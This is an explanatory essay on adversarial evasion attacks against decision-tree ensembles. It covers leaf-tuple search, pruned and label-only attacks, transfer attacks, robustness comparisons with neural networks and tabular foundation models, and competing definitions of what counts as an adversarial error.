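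Take (3, 3) as the original and (7, 6) as the starting point. The starting point reaches the "no" leaf of every tree, and its sum is 0.8, so its label is "plus". The nearest point to (3, 3) in its box is (6, 5), at L1 distance 5. The attack can try to change each of the three leaves to "yes":

| Tree changed | New box | Sum | Nearest point | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none, since a can't be below 4 and at least 6 | | | |
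| 2 | a from 4 to 6, b 5 or more | 2.3 | (4, 5) | 3 |
| 3 | a 6 or more, b below 5 | −0.8 | (6, 3) | 3 |

Changing Tree 3 would restore the label "minus", so the attack changes Tree 2 and moves to (4, 5). On the next step, changing Tree 3 gives (4, 3), at distance 1, with a sum of 0.7. No further single change helps, so the attack stops there, at the true minimum.

A different starting point can lead to a worse result. From (3, 7), the attack moves to (3, 5), at distance 2, and gets stuck there. Changing Tree 1 leads to (4, 5), which is further away. Changing Tree 2 contradicts Tree 1, and changing Tree 3 restores the original label. To reduce this risk, Zhang and colleagues start from 20 random inputs and keep the best result. They also make random jumps when the search stalls. They proved that the final tuple is better than some tuples that differ from it in several trees, but not that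 it is the best overall.

The attack saves time by ignoring trees that don't limit the current point. The point (6, 5) can come closer to (3, 3) only if a falls below 6 or b falls below 5, so the attack considers only Trees 2 and 3. On digit images with 400 trees, it had about 368 neighbouring tuples to check, which took roughly as much work as one ordinary prediction. It stopped after about 159 steps.

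Zhang and colleagues also tried a wider search that could replace any leaf and move the point as far as needed to reach the new one. On the ten-class digits, its edits were a quarter smaller by L2 distance, but it took 23 times as long.

For boosted ensembles on nine datasets, the attack's average L-infinity distance was between 1.00 and 2.15 times the true minimum. On the ten-class digits, it was 2.07 times the minimum, and the attack took 0.24 seconds, compared with 375 seconds for the exact program. On the Higgs physics data, the attack matched the exact average to three decimal places and took 0.036 seconds, compared with 52 minutes. For random forests under L2 distance, the attack never averaged more than 7% above the minimum.

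They compared their method with several others, including the region-based attack by Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues, which needs the training data as well as the trees. It searches only boxes that contain a training row of another class and takes the nearest point in them. Suppose the toy ensemble's only "plus" training rows were (5, 7) and (8, 9). An attack starting from (3, 3) would return (4, 5), at L-infinity distance 2. It would miss the closer point (4, 3) because no training row lies in that point's box.

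This approach took less than a thousandth of a second per input on two small medical datasets. On the ten-class digits, however, it changed images by an average L-infinity distance of 0.983, while the true minimum averaged 0.014 and pixel values range from 0 to 1. A space of 784 pixels has so many boxes that the ones near an image probably contain no training images.

### Pruning for repeated attacks

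The pruning method of Cascioli and colleagues allows changes only to the features that earlier edits changed most often, so it misses edits when those features are chosen poorly. For example, if earlier edits to the toy ensemble had all changed b, a search restricted to b would find nothing for (3, 3) within a budget of 1, although raising a to 4 works.

They control these misses with a statistical test. They attack 100 inputs with the full search, rank the features by how often the edits changed them, and keep the top 5%. On the next 100 inputs, they count how often the restricted search misses an edit that the full search finds. If they can't conclude from this count, with 90% confidence, that the miss rate is below 25%, they widen the set to 10% of the features, then 20%, 30% and finally 40%. The chosen sets averaged 17% of the features, and the restricted search found an edit for 90%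 of the inputs that had one.

Cascioli and colleagues call the version that falls back on the full search the "mixed" setting. It needed the full search for 10.5% of inputs, and it finds an edit within the budget whenever the full search alone would have. In the final paper, presented at NeurIPS 2024, the pruned search was 9 times faster than the full search on average and up to 36 times faster, compared with 7.7 and 35 in an earlier version. The mixed setting was 4 times faster on average and up to 21 times faster. The final figures cover both the exact program and Veritas, run on boosted ensembles, random forests and forests trained for robustness.

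The mixed setting's guarantee covers whether an edit exists within the budget, but not how small that edit is. If the pruned search finds an edit, the program accepts it, even when a smaller edit using other features exists. Measurements of robust accuracy therefore stay the same, but estimates of the minimal adversarial distance can be too large. Cascioli and colleagues also found no consistent gain on datasets with fewer than 25 features, which include many ordinary tables.

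The same paper compares Veritas with the leaf-tuple attack on boosted ensembles for four datasets. Both had the same success rate, but Veritas was 25 to 60 times faster. On 10,000 digit images, the leaf-tuple attack took 48 minutes and Veritas took less than one. However, Veritas only had to find an edit within a fixed budget, while the leaf-tuple attack tries to make its edit as small as possible. Two of the researchers who built Veritas also co-wrote the paper.

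### Attacks that see only outputs

An attacker who can't read the trees can still submit inputs and see their labels. Boundary search starts from any input with a different label and repeatedly halves the line between it and the original. If the original is (3, 3), the attacker can start from (9, 9), which is a "plus". The midpoints (6, 6) and then (4.5, 4.5) are also pluses, but the next one, (3.75, 3.75), is a minus. The boundary therefore lies between the last two, and more queries narrow it down to (4, 4). The attacker then tries nearby points along the boundary and finds that b can return to 3 while the label stays "plus".

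Sign-OPT, by Minhao Cheng and colleagues, makes this search more systematic by treating the distance to the boundary as a function of direction. Unlike the model's output, this distance usually changes gradually. From (3, 3), the boundary is 1 unit away in the direction of increasing a and about 1.41 units away along the diagonal. The distance falls steadily as the attacker turns from the diagonal towards a, so the attacker has a slope to follow even though the trees' output has none. But a search that starts in the direction of increasing b can get stuck at (3, 5), because the boundary there is 2 units away and a small turn to either side increases the distance.

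Zhang and colleagues tested Sign-OPT and a similar label-only attack, HopSkipJump, on boosted trees. On the ten-class digits, their average L-infinity distances were about 14 and 8 times the true minimum, respectively. On a small diabetes dataset, Sign-OPT's distance was about 1.5 times the minimum. Both attacks use many queries per step, 200 for Sign-OPT and between 100 and 632 for HopSkipJump.

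Some models also return a score, which shows whether an edit is helping before the label changes. The Cube attack, by Maksym Andriushchenko and Matthias Hein, randomly moves a few features to the edge of an L-infinity budget and keeps the change if the score moves towards another class. On the ten-class digits, its average distance was 4 times the minimum, shorter than that of either label-only attack. On a breast-cancer dataset, its average distance was about twice that of the label-only attacks.

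Zhang and colleagues also describe an attack by another group, led by Fuyong Zhang, on forests with binary inputs and binary tree outputs. The attack estimates a weight for each feature from data and uses the weights to choose which features to flip, aiming for a small L0 distance. If the forest is hidden, the attacker trains a substitute model and attacks that.

### Transfer from a substitute model

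In a transfer attack, the attacker edits an input to fool one model, then uses the edited input on another. Goodfellow reported in 2015 that adversarial examples carry over between models with different architectures. Papernot and colleagues tested whether this extends to trees. They trained five models on the same 50,000 digit images: a neural network, a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs probabilities), a support vector machine (here a linear model that keeps a wide margin between classes), a nearest-neighbour classifier and a single decision tree. They then edited images to fool each model and measured how often the other models misclassified them.

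The decision tree was the most vulnerable, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of the edited images, depending on which model the edits targeted. It misclassified 87.42% of the images edited to target the logistic regression. The neural network was the most resistant, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27%.

Edits made against the tree fooled the neural network at most 38.27% of the time. This rate can't be fairly compared with the rate in the other direction, because the edits made against the tree were about a tenth as large by L1 distance as those made against the neural network and the linear models. In another experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 images. Edits transferred less readily between trees than between logistic regressions, where the rate was above 94%. Trees trained on different images may test different pixels,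 so changing a few pixels can fool one tree and leave another unaffected.

The high rates for the decision tree call for some caution. The edits made against the neural network and the logistic regression shifted pixels by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to cross many thresholds at once. A single tree also misclassifies some unedited digits, and the rates as defined for this experiment don't subtract those errors. The experiment did not include a random forest or a boosted ensemble. The paper's "ensemble" is a vote among the five model types, and it misclassified up to 44.14% of the edited images.

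The attacker in the experiment also has the target's training data. An attacker without that data must train a substitute on the target's answers to queries. Papernot and colleagues began with 100 images, labeled them by querying the target, and trained a substitute. They then moved each image a small step in the direction to which the substitute was most sensitive, queried the target again, and retrained. One variant limited the number of new images per round, which cut the total from 102,400 queries to 3,600.

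Substitute models worked poorly when the target was a tree. Neural-network substitutes agreed with the tree on 49% to 63% of test images, and with the other targets on 77% to 89%. Logistic-regression substitutes agreed with the tree on only 34% to 42%. In the paper's best-known results, attacks on commercial services reached misclassification rates of 96.19% at Amazon and 88.94% at Google, using 800 queries each. But Amazon's model was a logistic regression and Google did not disclose its model type, so those attacks provide no clear evidence about trees.

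### Comparing the attacks

The times below are average seconds per input on nonrobust boosted ensembles under L-infinity distance, as Zhang and colleagues measured them.

| Attack | Access needed | Guarantee | Distance | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to another leaf | One tree | Finds a flip, not the smallest | None minimised | No time given |
| One feature at a time | All trees | None | L0 | Visits each node at most once per round |
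| Leaf-tuple | All trees | Best among some nearby tuples | L1, L2, L-infinity | 3 to 72 times faster than other empirical attacks |
| Region-based | All trees and training data | Best among the boxes it searches | L1, L2, L-infinity | 0.0008 to 55 s |
| Pruned search | All trees | None if it finds nothing | L-infinity | 9 times faster than full search |
| Mixed search | All trees | Finds an edit in the budget if full search can | L-infinity | 4 times faster than full search |
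| Cube | Scores | None | L-infinity | 0.2 to 5.5 s |
| Sign-OPT | Labels | None | L2, L-infinity | 0.3 to 4.4 s |
| Transfer | Labels, or similar training data | None | Depends on the attack used on the substitute | 3,600 queries to train a substitute |

Zhang and colleagues give the range of 3 to 72 as a summary, but their detailed results include exceptions. The region-based attack was faster than theirs on the three smallest datasets, although it made larger edits.

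Anyone can check a successful attack by running the edited input through the ensemble, and the size of the edit is an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance. A failed heuristic attack gives no lower bound, because the search may have missed an edit that works. For example, a leaf-tuple search that gets stuck at (3, 5) finds no edit of (3, 3) within an L-infinity budget of 1.5, and a gradient attack finds none at any budget. Both miss the working edit to (4, 3), which is one unit away.

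Weak attacks can therefore make a model look more robust than it is. On the ten-class digits, Sign-OPT's edits averaged 0.195, while the true minimum averaged 0.014. Someone who tested that ensemble with Sign-OPT and a budget of 0.1 could count many images as safe when much smaller edits would change their predicted class. Robust accuracy estimated from attacks alone is an upper limit on the true value. A lower limit requires verification, for example with the bounds from Veritas.

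## Have the attacks been confirmed by experiment, and are trees weaker than neural networks?

The experiment that Wei Dai cited on LessWrong compared two tree ensembles with five other models on one task, telling handwritten 2s from 6s. It confirmed that very small edits change the predictions of both ensembles. Its finding that trees are less robust than neural networks is less certain, because the researchers could measure robustness exactly for the trees but not for the network.

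### The 2-against-6 experiment

Kantchelian and colleagues took their images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They chose it because they considered its labels free of errors, because each pixel is a separate feature that can vary independently, and because readers can judge an edited image by eye. Each image has 784 features with values from 0 to 1. They used 11,876 images for training and 1,990 for testing.

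| Model | Size | Test error | Search for the smallest edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1,000 trees, depth 4 | 0.25% | Exact |
| Random forest | 80 trees, depth up to 22 | 0.20% | Exact |
| Linear, L1 penalty | One weight per pixel | 1.5% | Exact |
| Linear, L2 penalty | One weight per pixel | 1.5% | Exact |
| Polytope machine | 30 linear classifiers per class | 0.20% | Exact |
| Neural network | Hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 units | 0.25% | Best effort |
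| Kernel machine | Not fixed in advance | 0.25% | Best effort |

The two linear models are logistic regressions that differ in how training discourages large weights. The L1 penalty pushes many weights to zero, leaving the rest on a few pixels, while the L2 penalty spreads weight across more pixels. The polytope machine scores each class by the highest output among its thirty linear classifiers, which makes it equivalent to a shallow neural network. The kernel machine is a support vector machine that labels an image by its similarity to selected training images.

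On 1,990 test images, an error rate of 0.25% means five mistakes and 0.20% means four. The linear models made about thirty each.

Kantchelian and colleagues then picked 100 test images that all the models classified correctly. For each image, model and distance (L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity), they looked for the smallest edit that changed the predicted label.

Both tree ensembles ranked at the bottom for robustness under all four distance measures. Kantchelian and colleagues called the L1 and L2 changes that fooled them "negligible". The neural network and the polytope machine were about equally robust, and the kernel machine appeared hardest to fool overall. The linear model with the L1 penalty was much easier to fool than the one with the L2 penalty. The researchers attributed this to the L1 model's few heavily weighted pixels, since a small change to one of them changes the output a lot.

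The ranking does not follow accuracy, since the linear models made about seven times as many mistakes as the forest but took larger edits to fool. This fits the polka-dot analogy from the LessWrong thread and shows that a model doesn't need linear units to be easy to fool.

### How far the comparison holds

Kantchelian and colleagues used a solver that returns the true minimum for the trees, the linear models and the polytope machine. They had no such method for the neural network and the kernel machine, so they used gradient descent for three of the distances and, for L0, a search that changed one pixel at a time and tried a grid of values for it. Their results for those two models are therefore only upper bounds on that minimum.

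Suppose the smallest edit that fools a forest is known to have size 1, and the smallest edit found against a neural network has size 3. The network's true minimum might be 3, but it might also be 0.5, which would make the network the weaker model. The smallest edit found can overestimate the network's robustness but never underestimate it. Showing that the forest is weaker would require a proof that no edit of size 1 or less fools the network.

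Label-only attacks on boosted trees overestimated the minimum distance many times over, but gradient descent should have a much smaller error on this network, because the network's output responds to tiny changes. The estimates for the network were also close to the polytope machine's exact distances, which makes them at least plausible. But the two models have different structures, and the similarity could be a coincidence.

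The network was also small and old-fashioned even for 2016, with 150 hidden units and no pre-training or dropout (switching off random units during training). Its results do not carry over to the large networks that dominate image recognition. The task was narrow too, covering only one pair of digits that look quite different from each other.

Kantchelian and colleagues chose each model's settings by its error on the test set, because they wanted the best version of every model and weren't trying to compare accuracies. The error rates in the table are therefore probably a little too low. I see no obvious reason this would make trees look more fragile than the other models, though the settings chosen for accuracy may not be the most robust for any model. Requiring every model to classify the 100 images correctly matters even less, because the models' mistakes together cover less than 5% of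 the test set.

Two findings hold despite these objections. Trained tree ensembles with almost no ordinary errors can change their answer after very small edits, and on this task they are weaker than the linear models and the polytope machine, a comparison in which all the distances are exact. They are probably also weaker than the particular neural network tested, but this has not been proven. The transfer experiment by Papernot and colleagues also suggests that trees are weaker, but it used a single tree instead of an ensemble.

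### Minimal distances on nine datasets

Chen and colleagues later measured exact L-infinity distances for ordinary boosted ensembles on nine datasets. Zhang and colleagues reran the exact program on the same ensembles to test their leaf-tuple attack, and added L2 distances and random forests.

Both groups rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so a distance of 0.05 is a twentieth of the feature's range. If incomes in a table run from 0 to 200,000, an L-infinity distance of 0.05 allows income to change by up to 10,000 and every other feature to change by up to a twentieth of its range at the same time. The scaling makes features comparable but depends on extreme values. If one person in the table earned 2 million, the same distance would allow income to change by up to 100,000.

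The first column of distances below comes from Chen and colleagues, and the other three come from Zhang and colleagues. Each distance is an average of exact minima. Most averages for boosted models cover 500 test inputs, or the whole test set if it was smaller. Those marked with an asterisk cover only 50 inputs, and the averages for forests cover 100.

| Dataset | Boosted, L-infinity (2019) | Boosted, L-infinity (2020) | Boosted, L2 | Forest, L2 |
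|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.222 | 0.280 | 0.402 |
| Diabetes | 0.049 | 0.056 | 0.073 | 0.146 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.057 | 0.065 | 0.183 | 0.194 |
| ijcnn1 (22-feature benchmark) | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.028 |
| All ten digits | 0.011* | 0.014* | 0.043 | 0.018 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 0.014* | 0.013* | 0.049 | 0.066 |
| Webspam (web pages) | 0.00076 | 0.0008 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
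| Covtype (forestry) | 0.028* | 0.028* | 0.042 | 0.055 |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 0.0028* | 0.004* | 0.007* | 0.009 |

The two L-infinity columns mostly agree. The largest relative gap is on Higgs, where both averages rest on 50 inputs.

Pixels in these image datasets have 256 grey levels, so 0.014 corresponds to between 3 and 4 levels. On average, an attacker can alter the ensemble's answer about a digit without changing any pixel by more than that. The forest's L2 distance of 0.018 is smaller still in total, and could be a change of fewer than 5 levels to a single pixel.

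The 2-against-6 task was one of the easier ones for trees. The smallest L-infinity edits there were four to five times as large as on all ten digits. With ten classes, an image could lie near any of nine wrong labels instead of one, but the two ensembles also differ in size, which may account for part of the gap.

On the breast-cancer data, by contrast, the average L-infinity distance of the edits is more than a fifth of the range. A change of that size in a medical measurement might well separate a harmless tumour from a dangerous one. So tiny edits suffice for most of these datasets, but not all.

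Forests took larger L2 edits to fool than boosted ensembles on seven of the nine datasets, and smaller ones on ijcnn1 and the dataset of ten digits. Zhang and colleagues did not match the two kinds of model for size, so this is weak evidence that either is more robust in general.

Cascioli and colleagues extended the confirmation to ten datasets with 33 to 784 features, attempting 10,000 edits on each. These included road safety and vehicle data as well as most of the larger datasets in the table. Random forests usually took longer to attack than boosted ensembles. On a prostate dataset, the exact program took about 13 minutes on the boosted ensemble and hit the six-hour limit on the forest. But a longer search doesn't mean that fooling the model takes a larger edit, and on half of the datasets the attacks had a larger budget against forests than against boosted ensembles.

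### Trees, deep tabular models and foundation models

Most people use trees on tables rather than images. A comparison on ordinary tables has to include newer competitors, among them tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on large numbers of synthetic tables. Given a set of labeled rows and the rows to classify, these models make predictions without further training.

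Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked nine models on three datasets. The models were two foundation models (TabPFNv2 and TabICL), five neural networks designed for tables, a random forest and an XGBoost boosted ensemble. The data and the seven conventional models came from TabularBench, an earlier benchmark in which deep tabular models proved vulnerable to attack.

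- LCLD holds credit applications, with 28 features.
- URL holds legitimate and phishing web addresses, with 63 features.
- WIDS holds records of intensive-care patients and whether they survived, with 186 features.

An edited row counted only if it satisfied every rule about how the features relate to one another. There were 9 rules for the credit data, 14 for the web addresses and 31 for the patient data.

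Djilani and colleagues attacked only rows from the positive class, the class of interest, and reported the percentage that the model still labeled correctly. They call this robust accuracy, but it is narrower than the usual measure. A model that labeled every row positive would score 100%, so a high figure can partly reflect a tendency to predict that class. The table gives the percentage before and after their strongest attack.

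| Model | Credit | Web addresses | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| STG (neural) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| VIME (neural) | 67.1 → 2.8 | 92.5 → 47.1 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
| TabTransformer (neural) | 70.2 → 5.6 | 93.6 → 8.3 | 75.5 → 46.0 |
| RLN (neural) | 68.1 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
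| TabNet (neural) | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation) | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL (foundation) | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

The random forest ranks second on two datasets and second from last on the third, and XGBoost is mostly in the middle, so trees do not come last here. On these datasets, the neural networks differ more from each other than from the trees, so the choice of network matters more than the choice between networks and trees. On the credit data, for example, STG classified more than half of the attacked rows correctly, while RLN classified almost none correctly.

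The attack was not equally strong against all nine models, though. It has two stages, a fast gradient attack followed by a genetic search, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate edits and keeps the best. The gradient attack can't run on trees, so only the search was used against them. For some of the neural networks, the gradient stage accounted for nearly all of the attack's effect, and on the credit data it alone cut RLN from 68.1% to 0.2%.

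Djilani and colleagues also tested each model on the edits they had made against the others, and the results show that their direct attack on the forest was weak. On the credit data, the forest's accuracy was 27.5% under direct attack but only 6.5% on edits made against VIME. Its true accuracy under attack therefore can't be above 6.5%. If each model is scored by its lowest accuracy across the nine sets of edits, the forest drops from second place to fifth, while XGBoost's score falls only from 10.3% to 10.2%.

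The search may also have stopped too early. The figures in the table come from 100 rounds, but when the researchers extended the search from 50 rounds to 200, the share of web addresses classified correctly fell by more than half for both foundation models. Only this search tests the trees for weak points, so I would read their scores only as upper limits.

The models were also trained differently. The foundation models could take only 10,000 rows of labeled data, while the credit dataset has more than a million, and the conventional models had gone through 100 rounds of tuning. Those differences might be acceptable to a buyer who wants the more robust product, but they make the comparison unsuitable for judging whether trees are inherently weaker.

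A stricter test looks possible for at least one of the same datasets, the intensive-care records. All 31 rules for those records are linear, and Kantchelian's program can handle linear constraints, so a solver could in principle compute the trees' exact distances. The comparison would also require proven lower bounds for the neural networks.

More recent work on foundation models does not fill this gap. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN had a higher average score than XGBoost across 49 datasets, both on clean data (0.854 to 0.828) and under each of eight attacks. Its lead grew under three attacks and shrank under five, so its higher scores under attack mostly reflect its better performance on clean data. Under one attack, the lead was 0.020 and the confidence interval included zero. The attacks also appear to be mostly corruptions of the training data or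 transformations of whole features, which is a different threat from a small edit to one row at test time.

On present evidence, trees are weaker than some simple models at telling 2s from 6s, but nobody has established whether trees or neural networks are weaker in general. I would guess that neither is, because the neural networks in the 2025 comparison vary so widely.

### Did anyone check the edited inputs?

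The experiments establish that predictions change. The evidence that the new predictions are wrong is much thinner.

Kantchelian and colleagues print several edited 6s that the models labeled as 2s, so readers can judge those themselves. They do not report asking people to label the edited images. The closest they come is in a different part of their work, where they allowed edits of up to 28 pixels and argued that this is too few to make a 2 look like a 6 to a viewer.

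Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, show edited digits and clothing images that fool ordinary boosted ensembles of 200 trees. They describe the changes as imperceptible noise. They made the images with a label-only attack, which tends to make larger changes than necessary. In the exact measurements on the ten digits, the same attack averaged 0.070, while the true minimum was 0.011. The smallest edits should therefore be even harder to see than the ones shown. The researchers judged only a few examples by eye, but their description is hard to doubt for changes of 3 or 4 grey levels. One digit needed a much larger change to fool their hardened ensemble, and they noticed that the edited version had begun to look vaguely like an 8.

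Cascioli and colleagues count an edit as adversarial if the model classified the original correctly, the edit stays within the budget and the label changes. This definition does not depend on the true label of the edited input. Their budget for digits was 0.3, or about 76 grey levels per pixel, far more than the minimal distances in the table above. A label change within that budget is therefore weaker evidence of an error than one at a distance of 0.014.

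Researchers have even less evidence about whether edits to tabular data preserve the correct label. The rules that Djilani and colleagues imposed can exclude an impossible row, such as one with a negative salary, but they can't establish whether a loan applicant with the edited values would still default or a patient with the edited values would still die. People can't judge this by looking at the row, the way they can with a picture of a 6.

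## When does a changed prediction show an error rather than a change of meaning?

An attacker can change the answer of any classifier that uses both of its labels. If an input that the model labels minus is moved in a straight line towards one that it labels plus, the label must switch somewhere on the way. The objector on LessWrong argued that crossing this boundary exposes a fault only if the boundary is in the wrong place. Even a perfect model changes its prediction when an input crosses its boundary, and the new prediction is correct.

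Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, built two classes of images for which the objection holds exactly. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear classifier on 5,000 images of each class, and it learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. A standard attack for creating adversarial examples therefore lightens the whole right half of a black image, turning it grey at the boundary and white beyond it, so the image becomes a real member of the other class.

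A decision tree trained on the same images would do worse. Testing one right-hand pixel separates the classes perfectly, so an ordinary training program would stop there. An attacker could then flip the prediction by turning that pixel white, even if the other 4,999 pixels on the right stayed black. With 101 such trees, each testing a different pixel, the attacker would need to change 51 pixels, about 1% of the right half. The objection can therefore hold for one model but not for another trained on the same data.

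A low error rate doesn't rule out genuine errors near many inputs. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, studied inputs made of n yes-or-no features, with every combination equally likely. They proved that for any model that errs on 1% of these inputs, changing about 1.17√n features is enough to move half of all inputs to a point where the model is wrong. With 10,000 features, that is 117 changes. The proof covers tree ensembles, but real data are rarely spread so evenly.

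### Four possible outcomes of an edit

If the model classifies the original input correctly, an edit has one of four outcomes:

| | True label stays the same | True label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes | Error of oversensitivity | Correct update |
| Prediction stays the same | No event | Error of insensitivity |

The toy ensemble can produce all four. Suppose the true class depends only on b and becomes plus at b = 4, while the ensemble's own threshold for b is 5. Starting from (3, 3), a true minus:

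- Moving to (4, 3) changes the prediction to plus, but the input is still a minus. The ensemble is oversensitive.
- Moving to (3, 4.5) makes the input a plus, but the prediction stays minus. The ensemble is insensitive.
- Moving to (3, 5) changes both to plus, which is a correct update.
- Moving to (2, 2) changes neither.

If the original prediction was wrong, a changed prediction may correct it. With more than two classes, the true label and the predicted label can both change and the model can still be wrong, for example when an edit turns a 3 into a 5 and the model predicts 8.

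An attack program checks only whether the prediction changes, so it can't distinguish an oversensitivity error from a correct update. It also misses insensitivity errors, in which the prediction stays the same when it should change.

### Formal definitions of a successful attack

Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions of an adversarial example in the literature. Each compares the model's prediction on the edited input, h(x′), with a different value: the prediction on the original input, h(x); the true label of the original input, c(x); or the true label of the edited input, c(x′).

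- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The model changes its answer.
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the original's true label.
- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the edited input.

The optimal evasion problem uses the prediction-change definition. Researchers usually compute robust accuracy with the corrupted-instance definition, which suits cases where the user wants the original input's label but has only a damaged copy. Only the error-region definition guarantees that the model misclassifies the edited input. All three definitions agree if the model classifies every original correctly and no edit within the budget changes a true label.

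Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a correction that counts an edit only if the model was right about the original, the true label stays the same, and the new prediction is wrong:

h(x) = c(x) = c(x′) ≠ h(x′)

In practice, the true label comes from a reference classifier, such as human vision for images. The corrected risk is the share of inputs for which some edit within the budget changes the model's prediction but not the true label.

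A tree with a single test shows how much the definitions can differ. The tree predicts minus if a feature x is below 4 and plus otherwise, but the true class changes from minus to plus at 5. Inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the attacker can change x by up to 0.5.

| Original x | What an edit can do | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
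| 3.5 to 4 | Make the model call a minus a plus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 to 4.5 | Repair a prediction that was already wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4.5 to 5 | Turn a minus into a plus, which makes a wrong prediction right without changing it | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 to 5.5 | Turn a plus into a minus without changing the prediction | No | No | Yes | No |
| Share of all inputs | | 10% | 15% | 20% | 5% |

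Under the prediction-change definition, an edit that corrects a wrong prediction counts as a successful attack. The corrected-instance and error-region definitions include errors the tree makes on unedited inputs, because they allow an edit of size zero. The corrected risk measures only oversensitivity, so it leaves out the insensitivity errors between 5 and 5.5.

If the tree's threshold were 5 instead, the tree would always be right. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions would still give a risk of 10%, because a perturbation can flip the prediction for every input between 4.5 and 5.5. The other two definitions would give zero. So a flawless model can have a 10% risk under either of the first two definitions, as the objector suspected.

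Measuring robustness by prediction change can also make a model look more robust than it is. Diochnos and colleagues tested the FIND-S algorithm on inputs with 100 yes-or-no features. The true class is plus when every feature on some hidden list is "yes". FIND-S starts by requiring "yes" for all 100 features and drops a requirement whenever a plus example in the training data violates it. If the hidden list has 20 features, only about one input in a million is a plus, so the 7,232 training examples almost never include one and the model keeps requiring all 100.

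A random input has "yes" for about half of its features, so changing the model's prediction takes about 50 edits. But about 10 edits are enough to satisfy the hidden list, which changes the correct label to plus while the model still predicts minus. The model is therefore about five times as robust under the prediction-change definition as under the error-region definition. Its error rate on unedited inputs is close to zero.

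*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that researchers have not agreed on one definition, which makes approaches hard to compare. The error-region definition fits the word "error" best, but using it requires the true label of every edited input, and people cannot label every input within the edit budget.

### Why small distance is only a stand-in

Researchers usually assume that a small enough edit leaves the true label unchanged. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes this as spreading labels from known examples to nearby points. On this view, the edit doesn't have to be imperceptible, and the limit on its size should be as large as possible without changing the true class, so that the test covers more of the input space. Goodfellow also treats human labels as an approximation of the truth, because people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions.

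Even for simple images, edits of the same size can affect the true class differently. A slide by Goodfellow (2017), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, shows three edits with an L2 size of 3.96. One changes the true class, another is random noise that leaves the class unchanged, and the third turns the image into "rubbish" that belongs to no class. According to the slide, researchers typically allow an L2 size of 7.

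His 2018 lecture gives figures for handwritten digits, comparing the closest pairs of images from different classes with a 4 to which he added random noise. He left out the 1s because many look like 7s.

| Pair of images | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7, closest by L0 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| 7 and 9, closest by L1 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| 4 and 9, closest by L2 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
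| 4 and 9, closest by L-infinity | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The noisy image still shows a 4, but its L0, L1 and L2 distances from the original are larger than those between some images of different digits. L-infinity distance orders these pairs correctly because limiting it prevents an attacker from concentrating the edit on a few pixels to draw or erase a stroke.

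Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that finding a distance that fully solves this problem is as hard as the classification task itself. Such a distance would place every 3 closer to every other 3 than to any other digit, and likewise for the other classes. Anyone who had it could classify all digits from one labeled example of each, by choosing the nearest example.

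When the distance measure is imperfect, no single budget works for every edit. Suppose an edit of size 0.35 turns a certain 3 into a 5, while a noisy version of the same 3 lies at distance 0.4. A model robust up to 0.3 might misclassify the noisy 3, while one robust up to 0.4 classifies it correctly but must also classify the new 5 as a 3.

### Changing the label while the prediction stays fixed

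Tramèr and colleagues tested this with edits that change what people see. They call the edited inputs invariance adversarial examples. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019, using edits of any size that change the true label but preserve the network's output at an intermediate layer. Tramèr and colleagues looked only at the final prediction and limited the size of the edit. Without a limit, the attack would be trivial, because an attacker could replace an 8 with any other digit that the model already mistakes for an 8.

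The automated attack starts from a test image and searches for the closest image of a different digit, after slightly shifting and rotating the candidates in ways that don't change what digit they show. For L0, it then clusters the pixels that differ and copies only some of the clusters into the original, to keep the edit small. One such edit turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. The researchers also made some L-infinity edits by hand.

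They edited 100 random MNIST test images for each of the two distances and asked several people to label the results. An edit succeeded if more than 70% of the labelers agreed on a new digit.

| Edit | Budget | Success in changing the human label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Automated, L0 | Not fixed | 55% |
| Automated, L-infinity | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, L-infinity | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, L-infinity | 0.4 | 37% |
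| By hand, L-infinity | 0.4 | 88% |

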